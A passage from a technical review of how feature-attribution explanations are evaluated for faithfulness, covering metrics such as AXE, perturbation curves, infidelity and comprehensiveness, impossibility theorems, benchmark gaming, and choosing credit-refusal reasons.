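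In the four-feature model at input A, the slopes are (4, 3, 2, 1) and the contributions are (−4, 3, −2, 1). Their rank correlation is −0.4, so an evaluator who uses either list as the answer key will mark the other as wrong. An answer key can validate a metric only for the kind of importance that the key describes.

Rawal and colleagues also point out that most comparisons with coefficients use only signs and ranks. An explanation would get the same score whether the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. Chan and colleagues list linear models with known explanations as a next step in their work. A fair test on such models would need separate answer keys for methods that estimate slopes and methods that estimate contributions.

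### Judging explanations without perturbing the input

Rawal and colleagues have a further objection, to metrics that perturb an input and watch the output. LIME and SHAP build their explanations by perturbing inputs, so a metric that does the same may simply reward explanations that share its assumptions. Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest help to predict the model's output. For each record, the evaluator

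1. selects the n features with the largest attributions in magnitude;
2. finds the k records in the dataset that are most similar on those features;
3. uses the model's predictions for those k records to guess its prediction for the record being explained.

AXE is the share of records for which the guess is right. Suppose a model predicts 1 whenever x₁ is positive, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For an input at (2, 2), the records with a similar x₁ all have a prediction of 1, while those with a similar x₂ have a mix of both predictions. An explanation that ranks x₁ first therefore scores about 1, and one that ranks x₂ first scores about 0.5.

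The prediction gap on important features is 0 for both explanations unless the noise it adds is large enough to push x₁ below zero. With noise that large, many of the altered inputs no longer resemble the data.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to make LIME or SHAP produce misleading explanations. These models base their decisions on a protected feature such as race or gender, but they behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the method attributes the decisions to a harmless feature instead. The researchers constructed correct explanations, which put the protected feature first, and misleading ones, which put a harmless feature first. In ten comparisons on credit and criminal-justice data, AXE always gave the correct explanations the higher average score. The prediction gap on important features failed to favor the correct explanations in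 three comparisons, and the matching metric for unimportant features, where a smaller gap is better, failed to do so in seven.

The count may even overstate how well the prediction gap performs. In all four comparisons on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, explanations that named some other, irrelevant feature had a higher average prediction gap than the correct ones, but the test didn't count this as a failure. On four datasets with two kinds of model, both prediction-gap metrics also ranked random attributions surprisingly well.

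These results are good evidence that AXE can identify a single decisive feature when a model misbehaves on artificial inputs. They are much weaker evidence about other explanations:

- AXE ignores signs and sizes, so a gradient with every sign reversed gets the same score as the correct one.
- It works on tabular data and models with two possible outputs, and similarity between records is harder to define for images or text.
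- It rewards features that predict the output even if the model doesn't use them. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, an explanation that ranked x₂ first would score just as well.

The last weakness matters for audits because someone trying to hide the use of race could name a close proxy, such as postcode, instead. The misleading explanations in the test scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so their harmless features were evidently not close proxies. The printed algorithm also doesn't exclude a record from its own neighbours, which would make almost any explanation look perfect when k = 1.

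### Does agreement between metrics help?

If no single metric is trustworthy, an evaluator might use many and look for agreement. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) did this with LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. It covers images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, and its 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset produced 378,000 scores. Eleven of the metrics are meant to test faithfulness, and the rest measure how stable or simple an explanation is.

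For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks it received from different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, with all three kinds of metric combined, the metrics agreed better than random in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27 percent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM. Disagreement hardly depended on the model or dataset.

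Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods separately on each, and reporting both the average rank and its spread. This is better than relying on one metric that happens to favour a method. However, most of the faithfulness metrics in LATEC replace features with other values, and several are variants of the perturbation curve, so they could agree because they share a bias.

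In LATEC, the three metrics of simplicity almost never disagreed, but their agreement probably isn't trustworthy. The metrics rated Grad-CAM and attention maps as especially complex, which Klein and colleagues find implausible because those maps look more compact than the others. They suspect that the metrics are misleading for large images because all three treat each pixel separately, regardless of whether important pixels are next to each other.

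Disagreement between metrics isn't always a sign of error either. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can reverse the ranking given by either metric, because all three test different claims.

### Importance and direction in a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked attributions against the effects of changing the internal state of a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and computed attributions for the classifier.

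They then increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how much this changed the degree to which GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The importance score is the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of these changes. The direction score is the same correlation with the signs included.

| Attribution for the linear classifier | Importance | Direction |
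|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over reviews | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| The classifier's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP does better on importance and the weights do better on direction, so Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that importance and direction need separate evaluation. The difference between slopes and contributions explains much of the direction result. The weights are slopes, and the experiment always raised a feature, so the sign of the slope is the right prediction. SHAP gives contributions, multiplying each weight by the feature's distance from its mean in a background sample. Averaged over many reviews from the same dataset, that distance is close to zero, and its sign depends largely on which reviews happened to be in the two samples.

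SHAP's advantage on importance may come from the experiment's larger increases to features that are usually more active. SHAP takes the size of a feature's activity into account, but the weights don't.

The correlations also don't measure the faithfulness of SHAP alone. SHAP explained the classifier, for which its values were exact, but the measured effects came from GPT-2. A low correlation could mean that the classifier relies on different features from GPT-2.

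For a second classifier, a small neural network, the attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated fairly well with each other (0.42 to 0.80) but only weakly with the sizes of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28). Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the features that affect the language model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change in sentiment. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment or deleted the one word that carried the sentence's sentiment, then checked whether the attributions picked out the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. They suggest that deletions scored lower because a deletion spreads its effect over many features. Another possible reason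 is that deleting a word leaves its features at zero, which is close to the baseline for features that are rarely active, so their contributions are small.

The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. With all 116 features, the importance result for SHAP and the direction result for the weights both survived a correction for multiple testing, but no result survived the correction across repeated random samples of 20 features.

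### Results for each metric

In the table, "consistency" is the highest Krippendorff's alpha that Tomsett and colleagues found, and "beats random" is the diagnosticity that Chan and colleagues measured. The last column lists tests that the metric's design rules out or that no study seems to have published by December 2026.

| Metric | What it tests | Family it suits | Results | Missing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
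| Area over the curve, most relevant first | Whether removing the top features lowers the score early | Baseline-oriented | Passed: best possible score for exact contributions in additive models. Failed: exact linear gradients score like random orders; consistency 0.48 | Contributions with known values in deep networks |
| Area over the curve, least relevant first | Whether the score survives removal of the bottom features | Baseline-oriented | Failed: an edge detector scored among the best; consistency 0.28 | Contributions with known values in deep networks |
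| Area between the curves | Both ends of the ranking | Baseline-oriented | Passed: detects a reversed ranking. Failed: exact linear gradients | Alpha-type consistency |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the prediction needs the top features | Baseline-oriented | Passed: beats random in about 76% of pairs | Separate results for slopes and contributions |
| Sufficiency | Whether the top features are enough for the prediction | Baseline-oriented | Passed: beats random in about 74% of pairs. Mixed: training on incomplete inputs reversed the order of LIME and Anchors | Separate results for slopes and contributions |
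| Correlation with single-feature effects | Whether attributions are proportional to removal effects | Baseline-oriented | Passed: same top four as exact Shapley values. Failed: consistency 0.18 | A key for slopes in deep networks |
| Infidelity with small noise | Whether attributions predict the effects of small changes | Local | Passed: 0 for exact linear gradients. Mixed: in XAI-Bench, a good value for L2X despite no correlation with Shapley values | Diagnosticity; alpha-type consistency |
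| Directed prediction change | Whether signs and order match the slopes | Local | Mixed: random numbers rank low, but agreement with infidelity varies. Failed: exact linear gradients, if the evaluator ranks by signed value | Any independent test |
| ROAR | Whether a retrained model can do without the top features | Neither; it tests the data as well as the model | Failed: on the simulated wine data, SHAPR scored below random numbers | Consistency between single explanations, which it can't score |
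| ROAD | The same as deletion, with replacements that are harder to detect | Baseline-oriented | Mixed: the two removal orders agree better, but blurring a map usually improves its score | Contributions with known values |
| Prediction gap on important features | Whether noise in the top features moves the output | Local, ignoring signs | Mixed: right in 7 of 10 comparisons with misleading explanations. Failed: random attributions rank well | A key for signed slopes, which it can't check |
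| AXE | Whether the top features predict the model's output on real data | Neither; it tests a selection of features | Passed: right in 10 of 10 comparisons with misleading explanations | Close proxies; images and text; signs and sizes, which it can't check |

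## Can one number ever settle whether an explanation is faithful?

None of the metrics in the table suits both slopes and contributions. A better design could fix some of their faults, but there are arguments that no single metric could work for every explanation. The most formal argument is about contributions, the kind of attribution that removal tests favour.

### What contributions leave out

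Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising an applicant's income slightly would raise or lower the score. A method is complete, as before, if its attributions add up to s(x) − s(b). It is linear if, when the score is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

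Two small models show the problem. Both have the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0):

P = x₁ + 0.5x₂

Q = h(x₁) + 0.5x₂

The function h rises from 0 to 1.5 as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls by 1 per unit of x₁, so h(1) = 1. Every complete and linear method returns (1, 0.5) for both models, P and Q. But raising x₁ slightly from 1 raises the score of P and lowers the score of Q, so the attributions don't show which way the score would move.

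Removal tests don't reveal this. In both models, moving x₁ to its baseline lowers the score by 1 and moving x₂ lowers it by 0.5, so the attributions (1, 0.5) get the best possible area over the perturbation curve. The gradient of Q is (−1, 0.5), which correctly shows that raising x₁ would lower the score, but it gets the worst possible area because it ranks x₂ first. A high prediction-change score is therefore no evidence that an attribution correctly describes the effects of small changes.

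Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result with the same kind of construction. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, they find a model that has both by adjusting its output further from the input. The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, and the class of possible models to include ones that combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't, because their behaviour near the input determines their behaviour everywhere.

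"Guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user has to decide from the attributions whether the score rises or falls with a feature. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models where it rises, and q the lowest among all the models where it falls. The theorem is that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves p + q = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Because p and q are worst-case values, a rule could work for most of the networks people train and still do no better than a coin toss by this standard.

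Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output responds to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

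The theorem bears on a study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A value of zero doesn't justify that conclusion, because the score can return to its baseline value at the input and still be changing there.

The theorem doesn't cover every attribution method, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that none can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to tell whether a score responds to sufficiently small changes. The theorem also isn't limited to complex models, though *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes it that way, since the construction needs only two straight-line pieces outside the neighbourhood.

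*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes more broadly that, without assumptions about the model, users learn nothing from common local explanations that they couldn't learn from the prediction alone. The explanations become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. The proof relies on equally good models being able to use such features differently, so it seems to limit rankings meant to hold across several models more than tests of one fixed model.

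### No explanation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general reason why explanations can't be accurate for every purpose. They show that eight common methods all approximate the original model with a linear one. The methods differ in how they measure the error of the fit and in the set of altered inputs it covers, called the neighbourhood. For example, the gradient's neighbourhood is vanishingly small, while that of Integrated Gradients stretches from the input to zero.

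Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model g can achieve over all inputs z:

d = min over g of [max over z of error(g, z)]

According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood has a worst error of at least d on some other neighbourhood. This is because the explanation is itself a linear model, and every linear model has an error of at least d at some input. The explanation's worst error is therefore at least d on any neighbourhood that contains that input.

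No explanation can therefore be accurate everywhere unless the model is linear and d is 0. A given neighbourhood may still have a best explanation, and the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about.

Even for a linear model, an explanation can report either slopes or contributions. Han and colleagues count a method as successful only if it recovers the model's weights, so they recommend the gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data. This criterion is reasonable for someone who wants to reconstruct the model, but it counts correct contributions as failures. They also show that Integrated Gradients would recover the weights if a small change to the error calculation removed its multiplication by the input.

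Experiments by Han and colleagues show how much the evaluator's choice of neighbourhood matters. They trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 health, economic and demographic measures. For 100 test records, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, so a smaller change in the prediction was better. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern when they altered the top-ranked features, and on credit data. The explanations were the same in both tests, so this is good evidence that removal tests are biased against slopes for neural networks too.

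### Metrics as targets

Once an evaluator has chosen a metric, a developer can search for the explanation that scores best on it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency with beam search. Even the simplest version, which keeps only one candidate at each step, scored better than LIME and was more than ten times as fast. The paper concludes that anyone who judges explanations by these two metrics might as well use the search. Hase and colleagues also searched for explanations this way. *DeepFaith* (2025) combines ten faithfulness metrics into a single objective for training a network that produces explanations.

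One number is enough if it measures exactly what the user wants to know. Someone who wants the five words whose removal lowers the model's score most should search for them, and the size of the drop then shows how good the answer is. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then querying the model until the answer is clear. One of their examples asks whether changing ten pixels by up to 5 percent can move a model's output by more than 1 percent. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to detect such a response with more than 90 percent probability and no false alarms.

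Optimising a metric becomes a problem when the metric stands in for something else, such as which words the model relied on. A method trained to score well will probably do so whether or not its explanations have improved in the way the evaluator cares about, so the score is no longer independent evidence.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far scores can rise without any improvement in the explanations. Their wrapper around a text classifier first detects whether the input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text with those words removed. It returns the classifier's usual output for a complete text, full confidence in the predicted class for the highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in that class for the remaining words. The table gives comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better, for four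 kinds of explanation on film reviews.

| Source of the highlights | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same, but random highlights now scored higher than LIME had on the original classifier. Hsia and colleagues conclude that such metrics are unsuitable for guiding research.

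One objection is that the wrapped classifier is a different model that does lose confidence when the highlighted words are missing, so comprehensiveness correctly measures its behaviour. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using these scores to compare models, or training models to raise them, than against using them to compare explanations of one fixed model. It still shows that a score can depend almost entirely on how a model treats texts that no user would submit.

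### What the metrics disagree about

Shanklin and colleagues propose a way to understand why metrics conflict. They break each metric into three parts: which comparisons it uses between the original input and altered ones, how it assesses the model's response in each comparison, and how it combines these assessments into one number. The table applies this breakdown to five metrics covered earlier.

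| Metric | Altered inputs | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | squared gap between predicted and observed score change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of n features at baseline | observed fall, paired with the sum of the attributions | correlation |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top feature removed, then top two, and so on | fall in the score | mean |
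| Comprehensiveness | top k features removed | fall in the score | none, since there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | only the top k features kept | how much of the score remains | none, since there is one comparison |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation are calculated from the attribution values, so their sizes matter. The other three metrics use the attributions only to choose which features to remove or keep.

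To prove that these differences can reverse a ranking, Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing a feature never raises the score. Removing only the first feature lowers it by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2, and only the fourth by 1. They compare three attributions, calculating comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the top two features and infidelity by moving one feature at a time to its baseline.

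| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one metric. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, but it does badly on sufficiency because keeping only its top two features produces a score of just 1.

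Shanklin and colleagues consider whether metrics might disagree because researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, or because the metrics are imperfect measurements of the same quantity. They argue instead that everyone agrees a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to be accurate about.

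The three metrics measure different things, so averaging them can hide the best explanation for each. Averaging could cancel out some of the error if they were imperfect measurements of one quantity. In the example, (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best average rank across the metrics, but it would badly mislead a user who wants to know the effect of removing one feature. It gives the first feature 2 instead of 12 and ranks it below two features that matter much less.

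### Which reasons should a lender give?

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the Wells Fargo procedure described earlier, which uses Shapley values to choose the reasons for refusing credit. They imagine an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency (late payment) adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

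| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley values split the joint effect of credit history and utilisation equally between them, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries instead. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

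Choosing the factors with the largest individual effects wouldn't solve the problem. The next table compares three possible notices, with each notice's comprehensiveness in the middle column and its sufficiency in the last.

| Factors named | Fall if both are corrected (higher is better) | Fall if only the other two are corrected (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
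| Credit history and utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |

An applicant who can correct two things would benefit most from the last notice. But credit history and delinquency alone account for little of the high score, because credit history has no effect without utilisation. The last notice therefore does better on comprehensiveness, while the one based on Shapley values does better on sufficiency.

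Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so measuring each factor's effect separately would give neither any weight. They don't propose a rule to replace Shapley values. US rules require a lender's reasons to be accurate but don't specify how to divide a joint effect.

The setting does help in choosing a baseline. A refusal notice explains why the lender turned someone down instead of approving them, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone just above the approval threshold. The official interpretation of the rules gives a similar comparison as an example. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this choice, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

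Other uses need different kinds of accuracy. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. If the applicant acts on a listed feature, the prediction should change, so false positives are harmful. The scientist can discard false positives but may miss a discovery if the explanation leaves out a relevant feature.

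### Are some metrics simply invalid?

This view risks excusing any metric, because a metric's defenders can usually find some claim that it tests. Other researchers think some metrics are bad. Shanklin and colleagues quote one conclusion that certain metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set a standard that many removal tests would fail. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated set of changes to the model's input or internal state. The attribution must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for them. Greying out half a photograph would fail the second condition for an ordinary image classifier. Madsen and colleagues trained their own language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in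 masked tokens, so its training prepared it for inputs where a mask replaces a missing token.

The training condition is sensible when an explanation is about ordinary inputs. It seems too strict when the explanation is about how a classifier will respond to damaged images, such as those from a faulty camera. Familiar inputs also don't guarantee a valid test. Even if a linear model had seen every partly removed input during training, prediction change would still be an unfair test of its gradient.

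Both views can be partly right because Shanklin and colleagues separate the choice of what to measure from how well a metric measures it. A metric can measure poorly even after the evaluator has specified the claim. For example, directed prediction change is supposed to reward correct slopes, but with signed ranking it can score random numbers above the exact gradient of a linear model, which makes it a poor test of slopes under any interpretation.

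An evaluator should therefore choose the claim first and then use the metric to judge only that claim. One number can settle a sufficiently narrow claim. If the true infidelity is zero for a given kind of noise, the attributions correctly predict the effect of essentially every change the noise can produce. But the evaluator usually has only a sample estimate, which is rarely zero, so someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable. Even a perfect result doesn't show whether the attributions correctly predict the effect of changes larger than those the noise produces.

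### What an evaluator should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

1. the model and the output being explained;
2. what counts as a feature, and whether the attributions are signed or absolute;
3. the baseline;
4. how the method represents a missing feature, or which perturbations it uses;
5. the path or sampling strategy;
6. which axioms the method satisfies;
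7. approximation error and randomness;
8. checks that the attributions depend on the model or its training data;
9. at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known ways the method can fail in this setting.

This would prevent many misunderstandings, but it mostly describes the attribution method, not the test. No item covers which claim the metric tests or how a random attribution scores. These omissions matter in Sarpong and Commey's own example, an imagined report on a credit model made of decision trees. The report explains the model with exact Shapley values and gives an infidelity of 0.012 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Shapley values are contributions, but infidelity with small noise tests slopes. The model's output is also constant between the thresholds at which its trees split, so small noise may often leave it unchanged, and an attribution of all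 zeros might get a lower infidelity than 0.012.

An evaluator reporting a faithfulness score should state at least the claim, the perturbation, the baseline, the ranking rule and the result for a random reference. The table lists these for two tests of the earlier three-feature loan model, with the applicant at (1, 1, 1).

| | Test of contributions | Test of slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The attributions rank the features by their contribution to the difference from the average applicant | The attributions predict how small changes in the features move the score |
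| Perturbation | One feature at a time goes to its baseline and stays there | Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every feature |
| Baseline | The average applicant, for both the attribution and the test | None |
| Ranking rule | Signed value, highest first | None, since the test uses the attributions' sizes |
| Result | Area over the perturbation curve of 0.50 for Integrated Gradients | Infidelity of 0 for the gradient |
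| Random reference | 0.35 expected for a random order | 0.0335 expected for standard normal random numbers |

For infidelity, the evaluator should also report the result for an attribution of all zeros, which is 0.0035 here. An attribution with an infidelity of 0.01 would do much better than the random numbers but still predict the score changes worse than an explanation that assigns no importance to anything.
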